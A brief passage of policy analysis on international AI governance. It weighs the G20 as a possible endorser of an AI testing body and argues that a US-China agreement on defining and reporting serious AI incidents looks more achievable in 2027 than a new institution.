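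The G20's advantage is that it includes the US, China and India. But it works by consensus and has no permanent staff, so it could endorse a testing body but could hardly act as one. Under the American presidency in 2026, the US and China both signed the Carolina Principles, which discourage laws specific to AI, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. An agreement on how to define and report serious incidents therefore looks more achievable in 2027 than a new institution. Washington and Beijing have already agreed to discuss incidents, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for common rules on reporting them.
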